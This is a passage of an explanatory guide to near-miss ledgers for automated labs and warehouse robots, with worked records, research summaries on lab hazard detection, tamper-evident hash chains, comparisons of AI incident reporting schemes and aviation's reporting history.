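| Ventilation | Measured airflow, position of the hood's window | A hood that is switched on may still be blocked |
| Vessel state | Temperature, pressure, fill level, sealed or open, and the age of each reading | A sealed vessel can burst |
| Equipment left running | Every pump, heater, cooler, stirrer and fan | A stop in one device may leave another adding material |
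| Safe state reached | The state, the measurement that confirmed it, and how long it can last | A flask may be safe for an hour but not until morning |

When a thermometer stops reporting, its last reading can be mistaken for a stable temperature, so the age of a reading matters. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose continuing to monitor during reaction and cooling waits and marking each measurement in the record as fresh or stale. In a laboratory, danger may develop during a long wait that a robot's motion log would show as idle time.

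Containers need identity codes because many of them look alike. *Labference* gives the example of a robot that puts a tube in a rack that a colleague later moves. To find the tube again, the robot has to remember which slot it used and locate that slot in the rack's new position. It can grip and lift a tube perfectly but still have taken the neighbouring one by mistake. The entry should therefore have separate lines for the tube the robot was meant to take, the tube it chose, and whether it picked that one up successfully.

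Checking the label isn't always enough, because the contents may be wrong. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made its intended product along with an unwanted compound of the same mass. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish them, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was in immediate danger, but with other chemicals the next step might have been unsafe. The remedy was a second kind of measurement that distinguishes the two compounds.

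Contamination can also spread after the original event. If a robot dips a dirty probe into a bottle, it may affect every later experiment that uses the bottle. The entry should list everything that shared the probe or the bottle afterwards, and stay open until someone has checked or thrown out each item.

People are safer when a laboratory runs overnight with nobody in the room, but nobody is there to smell solvent or hear a pump straining. The risk to people returns when someone comes in to collect the results. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) points out that the metal parts of a plate sealer, which closes trays of samples with heat, can stay hot after use, so someone can be burned by what they collect even if the program ran without error. The paper proposes blocking the handover until the temperature is low enough to touch. Any time the block holds back a hot tray, the event belongs in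 the ledger.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes a way to review runs that nobody watched. The system would match each line of the program with video of the robot and a history of the contents of each sample well, so that a scientist could go straight to the step that looked wrong.

### Safe-SDL's transactional protocol

*Safe-SDL* proposes treating each physical operation like a bank transfer, which either completes properly or doesn't go through. The protocol is called CRUTD after its first five phases (create, read, undergo, test and do), and a sixth phase confirms the result. In the table, the log entries for the request and for failures come from the framework itself, and the other entries follow from what each phase produces.

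| Phase | What happens | What the log should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The AI planner requests a change, such as a new temperature | The request, its source and the planner's stated reasoning |
| Read | The system reserves the equipment and reads all relevant sensors | The reservation and the starting state |
| Undergo | A simulation runs the whole change, including the states in between | Simulator version, assumptions, predicted temperatures and pressures |
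| Test | A program compares the prediction with the safety limits | Each limit, the predicted margin, and pass or fail |
| Do | The equipment acts while sensors compare reality with the prediction | Commands, measurements and any deviation |
| Confirm | The system checks the final state and releases the equipment | Target, result and tolerance |
| Abort, if a check or the operation fails | The system stops and tries to return to a known state | The phase that failed, the reason and the state reached |

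The log carries a cryptographic signature, and nobody can alter it afterwards. It is useful for a near-miss ledger mainly because it shows which phase failed, which narrows the search for the cause. A failure in the test phase suggests a bad request, while a failure in the confirm phase suggests faulty equipment or a poor prediction.

In *Safe-SDL*'s main example, a planner asks to add all of a catalyst at once so that a reaction finishes quickly. The system rejects the request because a simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, which is more than the reactor's cooling can handle. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. The rejected request deserves a full ledger entry even though it was only simulated, because a laboratory without the simulation step might have run it. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but gives no site, date or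 measurements, so the example is more useful for explaining the protocol than as evidence that the protocol works.

CRUTD is a proposed framework with some weak points. The idea of rolling back a failed operation comes from databases, where a program can restore the old values. A laboratory can't take a catalyst back out of a flask, so the abort phase needs a planned safe state for each stage of the process. The test phase depends on the simulation, which may be wrong about a new reaction, and *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions in that case. The sensor readings from the read phase may also be out of date by the time the equipment acts. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* traces many safety risks to running a program without checking the current state of the devices, which is a good reason to repeat the readings just before the do phase.

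Zhang and colleagues extend *Safe-SDL* with an event ledger that links every observation, proposal, decision and device response to the event that caused it. A reviewer can then tell whether the AI model made a wrong proposal, a safety check blocked an action, or a device failed to carry out an approved action. These three problems need different repairs, though each may look to a scientist like "the experiment didn't run". Zhang and colleagues have built an initial version of the control software but have not yet completed systematic tests of its safety.

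### Looking for hazards before the robot acts

A mobile robot's laser scanner can miss a small vial or a puddle on the floor. In *PREVENT*, Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a mobile laboratory robot cameras and gas sensors to find such hazards. While the robot drives, it continuously checks the 0.7 m of floor ahead and the surrounding air. Before it picks something up or puts it down, it moves its arm to a set position and inspects the target once.

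First, a fast image model checks for anything unusual and a gas sensor checks for solvent vapour. If either raises an alarm on the floor, the robot stops and a second image model classifies the hazard. If the classification is harmless, the robot continues. Otherwise it sends a person the image, the two models' results and the gas reading, and waits for permission to continue. That message contains most of what a near-miss entry needs. The entry would also need the robot's task, the person's reply and what the person found.

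No sensor was good enough alone. The fast image model was right in 92% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, and missed some small transparent objects. The gas sensor was right in 88% to 90%. Its readings for isopropanol, a common solvent, often fell below the alarm threshold even when the liquid was exposed.

The combined system made no errors in 60 runs, half of them with a staged hazard such as broken glass or a spill. Without it, the robot failed in all 30 comparable hazard runs. With only 30 hazards, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10% at 95% confidence, and the staged hazards resembled those in the training images. The checks lengthened hazard-free tasks by 8%, 15% and 57%. A busy laboratory might be tempted to turn the checks off to avoid a 57% delay, so the ledger should record whether they were on.

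*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors the room rather than the robot's path. Fixed cameras check for people who are on the floor or not wearing lab coats, and infrared cameras check for overheating. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, interprets the pictures and suggests where robots should go in an emergency. The system can then move the robots, play a warning or message staff.

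In a simulated test with recordings from a real laboratory, the better of two models recognised missing lab coats with 97.5% accuracy and possible accidents with 97%. The lab coat result depended on the wording of the question, and a single yes-or-no question gave only 74%. An entry based on such a model should therefore include the exact question as well as the answer.

Choosing safe positions for the robots was harder. In the fire tests, the two models together succeeded in 17 of 40 trials when they had only a map, and in 11 of 40 when they also had a list of all possible positions. They succeeded in 36 of 40 when an ordinary program had first removed the unsafe positions from the list, so much of that success was due to the program. Newer models may well do better, but Munguia-Galeano and colleagues concluded that the models they tested could not yet be trusted to make safety decisions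 autonomously and were more promising for alerting people.

The tests used a fire threshold of 55 °C. A fixed threshold at that level would raise an alarm every time a hotplate in view of the camera ran at 80 °C, so a working laboratory would need to set the threshold according to the planned temperature of each experiment.

### When the robot is unsure, or wrong

Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, tried to use the robot's own software to detect trouble. They trained up to 15 neural networks on overlapping samples of the same demonstrations and averaged the movements the networks proposed. When the networks disagree strongly for several steps in a row, a simpler controller with fixed rules takes over. The researchers based the threshold for strong disagreement on the amount of disagreement in successful runs. The table shows the success rates in simulation, using the best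 threshold for each task.

| Task | One network | Ten networks | Ten networks with backup controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a vial or beaker | 75.7% | 93.0% | 99.3% |
| Move it to another instrument | 67.7% | 69.0% | 97.0% |
| Insert a vial in a rack | 21.3% | 55.0% | 67.3% |

The results don't include the simpler backup controller running alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from switching at the right moment and how much from using the backup controller more.

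Higher success rates didn't always mean fewer accidents. Jones and colleagues counted a drop or a tilt of more than 45° as a safety failure, and switching to the backup controller did not reduce these failures in the insertion task. In the lifting task, the backup sometimes took over at a bad moment and tipped the object over. A laboratory that recorded every switch as a successful intervention would hide the spills that switching caused. Each entry should include the arm's position, what it was holding and how full the container was when the switch happened.

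Sometimes a vial sat badly in the rack but the networks agreed with one another, so no switch happened. Disagreement between networks is a useful trigger, but a laboratory also needs to check the result, for example with a camera image of the rack.

*LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the next step, working out what went wrong and how serious it was. The researchers generated more than 20,000 simulated robot runs, some normal and some with deliberate faults. The faults fall into five categories (perception, grasping, motion, logic and safety) and 11 types, such as a slipping object or a skipped step. The four severity levels are minor, recoverable, critical and catastrophic. The researchers then trained a vision-language model to analyse images from the runs.

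| Judgement | Familiar scenes | New objects and new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Did something fail? | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| At which image did it fail? | 77.2% | 41.4% |
| What type of failure was it? | 73.2% | 48.7% |
| How severe was it? | 83.2% | 46.0% |

The fall in the last row matters most for a ledger. In new surroundings, the trained model judged severity correctly less than half the time, and Qwen3-VL-8B, the general model it was built from, scored 43.3% without the training. Images alone also can't show whether a spilled liquid is water or acid. A laboratory could use such a model to suggest a failure type and find the relevant moment in a video, but a person who knows the materials should assign the severity grade.

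A single event could fit two levels of the severity scale, because "recoverable" describes what can be done afterwards and "catastrophic" describes the harm. An example in the appendix uses a different scale, with levels such as "dangerous" and "fatal". All the training data is synthetic, and Wang and colleagues expect real laboratories to differ from it enough to cause problems.

### Handing a repeated fault to a person

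The RoboChem-Flex campaign used a monitoring program to detect recurring faults. The program flagged every experiment with no product or no clear signal, and would halt the campaign after five in a row, because that many consecutive failures suggest a broken instrument.

Whether five is the right number depends on how often experiments fail for ordinary reasons. In the agent's campaign, only 2 of 23 experiments gave no product, so five such failures in a row would be extremely unlikely by chance. In an earlier campaign that people directed on the same platform, 27 of 50 gave no product. At that rate, even with nothing wrong, the next five experiments would all fail about 1 time in 22. Five experiments also take about five hours, which is too long to wait if the fault is a leak.

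When the fault happened again, a stricter rule caught it. Run R0060 produced a plausible yield of 25%, but the platform marked its own analysis as failed. The program kept the result out of the optimisation, paused the campaign, and let the operator choose between discarding the result, accepting it after an expert check, and repeating the experiment. The operator repeated it, and the same conditions gave a yield of 48.5%.

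Two runs later, R0063 failed in the same way, with an apparent yield of 27%, and the program paused again. The agent noted in its report that both failed runs had used similar reaction times, about 16 to 17 minutes. It suggested two possible explanations, an occasional fault in the analysis or a systematic problem under those conditions. It recommended one more repeat but left the operator to decide whether to run it.

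The operator asked where the failure had come from. The agent traced the failure mark to the platform's result file, and found that the pumps and reactor appeared to be working normally and that the raw measurements were available. This is a good model for a handover because the operator received the history, the competing explanations and the evidence while the equipment was idle. If the reaction needed cooling, the agent would also have to say how long the reaction could safely be paused.

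In another experiment, Möller and colleagues had the agent adjust a liquid mixture to control how flat its droplets sat on a surface. The program recorded every failed measurement as an angle of 180°, the worst possible value. Two of the failures involved mixtures close to the best ones found so far, so the false values steered the search away from a promising region. The agent later identified the error in the records and proposed treating failed measurements as missing. A person found that the measurements had failed because a backlight had shifted slightly and interfered with the camera software, which the agent could not have discovered from the data it had.

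The mistake only wasted time here, but the same mistake could be dangerous elsewhere. If a program records a broken thermometer's reading as 0 °C, a heater may keep heating.

### Few real cases are public

Very few near misses from real automated laboratories have been published in any detail. *Safe-SDL* lists four kinds of incident from working laboratories: AI-recommended conditions that produced more heat than the cooling could remove, robot collisions, misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures, and departures from protocol that compromised biological containment. It gives no dates, places, quantities or outcomes, so readers can't tell which were accidents and which were near misses. The hazards in *PREVENT* were staged. The best-documented real faults are in *La Agente Óptima*, and they threatened the results more than anyone's safety.

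The lack of published cases doesn't show that near misses are rare. Laboratories may not report them because a refused command leaves no damage to explain and a full account might reveal unpublished research. *Safe-SDL* suggests that laboratories pool anonymised records. This would help, provided the records keep the amounts and temperatures, which other laboratories need to tell whether their own equipment has the same weakness.

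### A worked record: 180 °C instead of 80 °C

In an invented example, at 02:10, when nobody is in the building, an AI planner commands a heater to heat a flask of toluene to 180 °C. Toluene is a flammable solvent that boils at 111 °C. The control software limits it to 100 °C and rejects the command. The planner sends the same command twice more, and the software then pauses the experiment and messages the chemist on call.

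| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended action | Heat to 180 °C and hold for four hours |
| Executed action | None; the flask stayed at 25 °C |
| Intervention | Software limit refused three identical requests |
| Materials and amounts | 50 mL of toluene, 5 g of dissolved solids; identity codes match the plan |
| Hazard class | Highly flammable liquid, harmful vapour |
| Process stage | Ingredients mixed, heating not started |
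| Ventilation | Hood on, measured airflow normal |
| Vessel state | 100 mL flask, open through a water-cooled condenser that returns vapour to the flask |
| Equipment left running | Stirrer, condenser water, hood |
| Safe state reached | Heater off, 25 °C for ten minutes; the plan allows 24 hours in this state |
| Actual outcome | One experiment delayed overnight |
| Worst credible outcome | Vapour escapes past the condenser and catches fire |
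| Other barriers | Condenser and hood not needed; heater's own cut-off set at 200 °C, too high to help |

At 3 °C a minute, the toluene would have started to boil after about 29 minutes. The heater's cut-off would not have acted, because 180 °C is below its setting. The software limit was therefore the only automatic barrier against boiling.

The reviewer first checks how reliable that limit is. Staff have entered limits for 38 of the 40 solvents in the store, so a similar mistake with a randomly chosen solvent would have got through 1 time in 20. If vapour then escapes the condenser 1 time in 10, and ignites 1 time in 10, the chance of a fire is

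1/20 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 2,000

The last two numbers are guesses. The reviewer treats a fire as seriously as a possible death or permanent disability, which gives a medium grade.

The log of the request includes the protocol the planner was using, which lists the temperature as 180 °C. The original published procedure lists 80 °C. There, the step number 1 is in the column to the left of the temperature, and the program that converted the page to text joined the two. When the reviewer reruns that program on the same page, it produces 180 °C again. The planner followed its instructions correctly, so "the AI made up a temperature" would be the wrong entry in the cause field, and retraining the planner would not have fixed the error.

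The same fault could produce errors that no upper limit would catch. A first step at 5 °C would become 15 °C, which is an ordinary temperature but could be too warm for a reaction that needs to stay cold. The reviewer therefore has staff compare every protocol that program copied with its original. They find nine with wrong temperatures, six of them within the existing limits.

The laboratory makes three changes, each with its own test.

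| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| The copying program keeps columns separate | The old version turns the original page into 180 °C; the new one gives 80 °C |
| The software refuses to heat any solvent that has no limit | A request for each of the two missing solvents fails |
| Staff set the heater's cut-off for each experiment, here to 105 °C | With the software limit disabled and a flask of silicone oil in place of toluene, the heater cuts out at 105 °C |

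The six accepted errors go into the ledger as a separate group entry. For each one, staff check whether the experiment ran and, if it did, what is now in the bottle.

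## What does a complete record look like?

The table below collects the fields from the earlier sections. "Machine" means that software fills in the field automatically, "witness" means anyone who was present or watching remotely, and "investigator" includes the reviewers and the people responsible for the changes.

| Group | Field | Status | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Permanent identifier | Essential | Machine |
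| | Time, place and machine | Essential | Machine |
| | Trigger or report that opened the entry | Essential | Machine |
| | Links to similar events | Essential | Investigator |
| | Open items, with owners and deadlines | Essential | Investigator |
| Intended action | Task goal | Optional | Machine |
| | Plan or movement sequence | Essential | Machine |
| | Objects the planner had detected | Essential | Machine |
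| | Command before and after any correction | Essential | Machine |
| | Generated explanation, labelled as such | Optional | Machine |
| Context | Sensor clip | Essential | Machine |
| | Software and map versions | Essential | Machine |
| | Safety limits in force | Essential | Machine |
| | Differences between clocks | Essential | Machine |
| | Load, battery and maintenance | Optional | Machine |
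| | Light, floor and anything unusual | Optional | Witness |
| Intervention | What acted, and how | Essential | Machine |
| | What it detected | Essential | Machine |
| | Times of detection, stop signal, response and standstill | Essential | Machine |
| | Smallest margin | Essential | Machine |
| | How operation resumed | Essential | Machine |
| | Account in the witness's own words | Essential | Witness |
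| | Harm done by the stop | Essential | Witness |
| | State of the other barriers | Essential | Investigator |
| | Designed stop, improvised stop or luck | Essential | Investigator |
| Assessment | Actual outcome | Essential | Witness |
| | Worst credible outcome | Essential | Investigator |
| | Chance of harm, with range and basis | Essential | Investigator |
| | Grade | Essential | Investigator |
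| | Immediate cause, marked as measured or inferred | Essential | Investigator |
| | Conditions behind it | Essential | Investigator |
| | Replay without the intervention | Optional | Investigator |
| Corrective change | Hypothesis about the cause | Essential | Investigator |
| | Change, with old and new version | Essential | Investigator |
| | Owner and date | Essential | Investigator |
| | Test that reproduces the event | Essential | Investigator |
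| | Side effects to look for | Optional | Investigator |
| | Result after a set exposure | Essential | Investigator |
| | Reason if nothing changed | Essential | Investigator |

An automated laboratory also needs the fields for materials, vessels and safe state in the section on laboratories.

The machine fills in 18 of the 39 fields and the witness only four, because long forms discourage people from reporting. *Developing a Near-Miss Reporting System for Roadside Responders* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a review of 13 reporting systems and a survey of more than 1,300 people who work beside traffic, such as tow-truck drivers and firefighters. Over 40% of the towing workers gave "too many incidents to report" as a reason for not reporting. The researchers recommend asking a few quick questions with preset answers at the scene, then sending a reminder to complete the rest at the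 end of the shift. In the warehouse, the worker could describe the event in a voice note and record harm and outcome with two taps on a phone.

A field can be essential even when nobody knows the answer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting template in which people mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. A ledger should use these labels for every field, because a blank could mean that the answer was "none", that nobody knew, or that nobody looked.

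### The warehouse record, from first alert to closure

Each row below is a separate addition to one entry, NM-0147. The dates, the witness's words and the details about the lamp were invented for this section, and the measurements come from earlier sections.

| When | Who | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 22:41 | Machine | **Identification:** robot 6, aisle 12. Opened because a stop for a possible person needed 83% of the available braking; the site's limit is 50%. |
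| | Machine | **Intended action:** collect a pallet from the far end; drive straight on at 1.5 m/s. No person on the planner's list of objects. |
| | Machine | **Context:** 40 s clip. Recognition software 4.1, scanner settings 7, stop zone 1.2 m. Clocks agree to within 0.01 s. |
| | Machine | **Intervention:** scanner detected an object at 1.2 m. Brakes responded at 0.2 s, standstill at 1.2 s. Smallest gap 0.15 m, lowest time to collision 0.45 s. Time of stop signal unknown. Automatic restart once the aisle was clear. |
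| Day 0, 23:10 | Worker | "I was reading a label. I heard it brake and stayed where I was." No contact or injury. The lamp overhead is out. |
| Day 0, 23:30 | Supervisor | **Cause (inferred):** the worker stepped out suddenly. |
| Day 1 | Investigator | **Cause revised.** Measured: the worker stood still while the robot covered the last 6 m, and is visible in the camera image but missing from the planner's list. Inferred: dark overalls and the broken lamp made recognition harder. |
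| | Investigator | **Barriers:** recognition failed, scanner worked, bumper not yet needed. A designed stop prevented harm, helped by the luck that the worker stood still. No similar entries found. |
| | Two reviewers | **Assessment:** worst credible outcome, a broken bone. Chance of injury 1 in 10,000, range 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 330. Medium. |
| | Site safety engineer | **Change 1:** stop zone now 2.0 m, settings 8. Rejected: closing the aisle, because workers collect goods there every few minutes. Reconsider after another medium or high entry. |
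| Day 2 | Site safety engineer | **Result 1:** 450 staged stops with a mannequin in dark overalls, smallest gap 0.93 m. Top of range now 1 in 1,000. Grade stays medium. |
| Day 3 | Maintenance | New lamp fitted. **Open item:** find out why nobody had reported the old one, by day 14. |
| Day 20 | Maintenance | **Item closed, six days late:** the fault form covered only robots. It now covers lighting. |
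| Day 30 | Recognition engineer | **Change 2:** software 4.2. On the saved images, 4.1 misses the worker and 4.2 detects them. Same result with the mannequin and the lamp off. |
| Day 60 | Recognition engineer | **Result 2:** 600 encounters with people, no misses. |
| Day 61 | Site manager | **Closed.** Worker told of the outcome. Original clip deleted; blurred copy kept. |

The dates show a weakness in the second result. Maintenance replaced the lamp on day 3, so the 600 encounters took place in better light than the original event, and the old software might also have done better in that light. The test on day 30, with the lamp off, is stronger evidence that version 4.2 works in the dark. Readers would miss this weakness in a summary that listed only the changes and the final result.

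A supervisor in a hurry might instead have written:

> Robot stopped, area cleared, restarted.

All of that is true, but it leaves these questions open:

- Was there a person in the aisle, or a box?
- What would the robot have done if nothing had stopped it?
- Which barrier acted, and which had already failed?
- How close did the robot come?
- Did "cleared" mean that a worker walked away or that someone moved an obstacle?
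- Which software was running, and which other robots use it?
- Did anyone check the robot before it restarted?
- Who has to prevent the next one?

If no trigger saved a clip, the robot will overwrite the data that could answer most of these questions within ten minutes.

### What makes it a ledger

A folder of good reports isn't yet a ledger. The difference lies in how people add to the records and find them again.

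A complete record has a **permanent identifier**, such as NM-0147, that never changes and is never reused. The identifier should contain no information that might turn out to be wrong, such as the event's grade or suspected cause. Sidhu and colleagues propose a scheme in which initial, follow-up and final reports share one identifier, and the system stamps each report with its submission time.

**Nobody edits or deletes an earlier addition to the record.** If someone types a gap of 1.5 m instead of 0.15 m, the correction is a new addition that points to the mistake. Readers normally see the latest value of each field and can click to see older ones.

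A complete record includes **dated revisions of the cause**, so the supervisor's theory should stay even though it lasted less than a day. Across many entries, the site might find that supervisors' first explanations often blame the worker and that the sensor data often contradicts them.

**Links between similar events.** Suppose robot 9, also running version 4.1, misses someone in a dim loading bay on day 12. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. A ledger can avoid the choice by giving each event its own entry and linking the two entries as suspected of sharing a cause. If a robot's trigger and a worker's report both open an entry for the same event, a different kind of link marks them as duplicates so the site counts the event once.

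**Visible open items.** An entry stays open until every item is finished, and overdue items go to the top of a list that everyone on the site can see. The lamp question was on that list for six days. Someone other than the owner of a change should close the entry, and a linked event with the same cause should reopen it.

### What a hash chain proves

A site manager with full access to the database could still change 0.15 m to 0.95 m after an injury. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. It uses hashes, the short codes described in the section on intended actions:

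1. For each addition, the software computes a code from the new text together with the previous addition's code.
2. It stores the new code and uses it when computing the next one.
3. Every week, it sends the latest code to someone outside the team, such as the workers' representative.
4. To check the ledger, anyone with a copy recomputes all the codes from the beginning and compares the result with the code the outsider holds.

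The codes here are invented and shortened. A real one, made with the standard method SHA-256, has 64 characters.

| Addition | Content | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901 | NM-0147: smallest gap 0.15 m | 7b20 | 4a07 |
| 902 | NM-0147: worker's account | 4a07 | d2b8 |
| 903 | NM-0148: opened | d2b8 | 61f3 |

If the manager changes the gap to 0.95 m, addition 901 might produce the code e85b, which no longer matches the 4a07 used in addition 902. The manager could recompute every later code, which would take a laptop less than a second for a ledger this size, but the last code would differ from the one the workers' representative received. Without an outside copy, the chain offers little protection against someone who controls the whole file.

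A plain checksum is weaker still. It can reveal a damaged file, but anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum for it. The draft ethical black box standard by Winfield and colleagues gives each record a checksum of this kind.

A chain with an outside copy shows that the additions up to that week are unchanged, complete and in their original order. It can't show whether someone left an event out or whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the supervisor had typed 0.95 m on the first night, the chain would have preserved the false number.

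Other checks are better for those problems. The site can find missing events by comparing the ledger with a counter in the scanner's own controller. If the controller counted 1,500 stops in a month and the ledger has 1,460, someone needs to explain the other 40. A reviewer can find false entries by comparing a random sample of the ledger with the saved clips.

Deleting a video on schedule would break the chain if the chained text contained the video, so the entry should contain only the video's code, with the video stored elsewhere. A code might not hide a worker's name, because anyone with the staff list could compute the code for each name and look for a match. The entry should instead contain a random reference number, with the name in a separate file that the site can delete.

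### Is the chain worth the trouble?

Sidhu and colleagues recommend that monitoring records be tamper-evident, that access depend on a person's role, and that the system log who opens them. Most databases can already restrict access by role and log it. A warehouse can let staff add records but not edit them, and give the administrator account only to someone who isn't responsible for the robots' performance. These restrictions prevent most tampering, though not by a dishonest administrator, whereas a chain only reveals tampering afterwards.

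For a single warehouse, the simplest protection against undetected changes to the ledger is to send its full text to an outsider each week. At five full entries a day and about 10 kB each, a year's text comes to about 18 MB, which is small enough to email. A full copy is also more informative than a code computed from the text, because it shows what changed and not just that something did.

The chain is more useful when the outsider shouldn't see the contents. A robotaxi company could send a regulator one code a week without revealing anything about its software. If the company later handed over its records, the regulator could check them against the codes. For most other sites, add-only permissions and a weekly copy are enough.

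### How AI incident schemes compare

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 countries, has published a common framework for reporting harm involving AI. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing sources. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

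The framework accepts near misses, because one of its severity levels is "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The warehouse stop would be a hazard with possible physical harm, and the system's role would be "failure to act", since the planner didn't detect something it should have. But the framework has no fields for the robot's next intended action, what stopped it, the timing, the remaining margin or the other barriers. A submitter could put all this in the description, but then nobody could easily search for every stop that ended within 0.2 m of a person.

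Two other projects show that these gaps are common. For *FLARE-AI*, a form for reporting flaws in AI systems, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting schemes, whose forms have between 7 and 53 fields. The middle column below lists the kinds of information in their survey, and few of the forms cover them all. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that two public databases of AI incidents had no fields for software version, severity or cause, and proposed a format that adds them.

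| Field | OECD framework | Survey of 12 schemes | Agarwal and Nene's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | Optional | Some forms | Yes |
| Cause | AI system's role, from a list | Some forms | Yes |
| Steps to reproduce the event | Optional | Some forms | No |
| Action taken afterwards | Optional | Some forms | No |
| Next intended action | No | No | No |
| What intervened, and when | No | No | No |
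| Smallest margin | No | No | No |
| State of the other barriers | No | No | No |
| Evidence that the change worked | No | No | No |

The survey's "intended behavior" category covers what the system should do in normal operation, which for the warehouse robot is to stop for people. It doesn't cover the robot's intended action that night, which was to drive on.

These omissions are reasonable given what the schemes are for. The OECD framework is meant to help governments compare events across countries and industries, and Perset and colleagues state that it gives no guidance on corrective action. Many people who submit reports to such schemes are also outsiders with no access to a machine's commands.

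An entry in the OECD's public monitor shows how little an engineer might learn from such a scheme. *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* concerns a former engineer's claim that the company fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. The entry lists the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, but no robot model, measured force or safeguard. Its AI-generated explanation classifies the case as an incident. According to the same explanation, no harm has occurred, which would make the case a hazard at most under the OECD's definitions.

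Mandatory reporting covers even fewer near misses. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by actual harm, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, so the warehouse stop would not qualify. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI. A site that wants to contribute to a public scheme can keep its own full ledger and copy the relevant fields into the public report, but it couldn't rebuild a ledger entry from that report.

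### A minimum version for a small team

A company with three robots and no safety department won't fill in a 39-field form. Longpre and colleagues found that people who submit reports want short forms and people who receive them want detailed ones, so their form requires six fields and offers up to 30. A small team can likewise ask ten questions about every event and add detail only for serious ones.

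| Question | Warehouse answer |
|---|---|
| Which event, machine and software? | NM-0147, day 0 at 22:41, robot 6, version 4.1 |
| What was the machine about to do? | Drive on at 1.5 m/s |
| What stopped it? | Laser scanner |
| How close did it come? | 0.15 m, measured |
| What else could have prevented harm? | The worker stepping away; perhaps the bumper |
| How bad could it have been? | Broken bone; medium |
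| Why did it happen, and how do we know? | Software missed the worker, as the camera image shows; dark clothes and dim light suspected |
| What did we change, or why nothing? | Stop zone from 1.2 to 2.0 m; new lamp; software update to follow |
| Who checks the change, and by when? | Site safety engineer, day 2; recognition engineer, day 60 |
| What did the check find? | Scanner: 450 staged stops, smallest gap 0.93 m. Software: 600 encounters, no misses |

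A web form that adds rows to a spreadsheet is enough for the ledger, provided the team sends a copy each week to someone outside it. The robot can record the answers to the first four questions if its software allows. The team can answer the rest at a weekly meeting, or sooner if the danger is still there.

The team should also attach the sensor clip and the saved command, even if nobody has time to study them, so that it can estimate a range for the chance of injury or run a replay months later. Many small companies buy their robots and can't see the planner's commands. They should write "unknown" for the intended action and ask the manufacturer for access, preferably before buying the next robot.

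## Do near-miss ledgers make machines safer?

Even a ten-question ledger takes hours that a small team could spend on maintenance or training, so it is worth keeping only if it prevents some harm. It can't help with events that nobody reports. Most of the evidence on what people will report comes from aviation and railroads, which have collected reports of close calls for decades.

### How aviation got people to report

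On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit high ground in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. An air traffic controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, which was too low for the terrain ahead. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national channel for warning TWA's pilots.

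The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA became the neutral operator of the scheme, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has expertise in aircraft but no power to punish pilots.

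A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what happened. An analyst may phone the reporter for more detail. The analyst then removes the names from the account and sends back the part of the form with the reporter's contact details. If the hazard looks serious, NASA alerts airlines, airports or manufacturers. NASA also adds the anonymised account to a public database.

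Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA pursues someone for unintentionally breaking a rule, that person can show the returned slip and avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents, and a person can use it only once in five years. The report must also reach NASA within ten days, according to *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, which compared 12 near-miss schemes outside medicine. Ten of the 12 were confidential, meaning that the scheme's operator knew who had reported but kept it secret. The other two were anonymous, which protects reporters more completely but makes it impossible to ask them follow-up questions.

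*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) puts the ASRS total at more than 1.1 million reports by 2013. Reports like these can prove that a hazard exists. Between 1988 and 1994, for example, people reported 34,404 cases of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude. There were at least that many, and that may be enough for a regulator to act on. But the reports can't show whether overshoots were becoming more common, because nobody knows how many went unreported.

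It is also hard to credit the ASRS with any particular fall in accidents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but engines, training and collision-warning equipment have improved too. The scheme covered the whole country from the start, so there is no group of airlines without it to use as a comparison.

Aviation also shows that warnings achieve little if nobody acts on them. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls* cites federal investigators' data on 15,214 close encounters there between planes and helicopters from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 13 a day. Pilots had reported near misses with helicopters for years, and another close call happened the day before the crash, but nobody had made a meaningful change.

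### Advice for the US military

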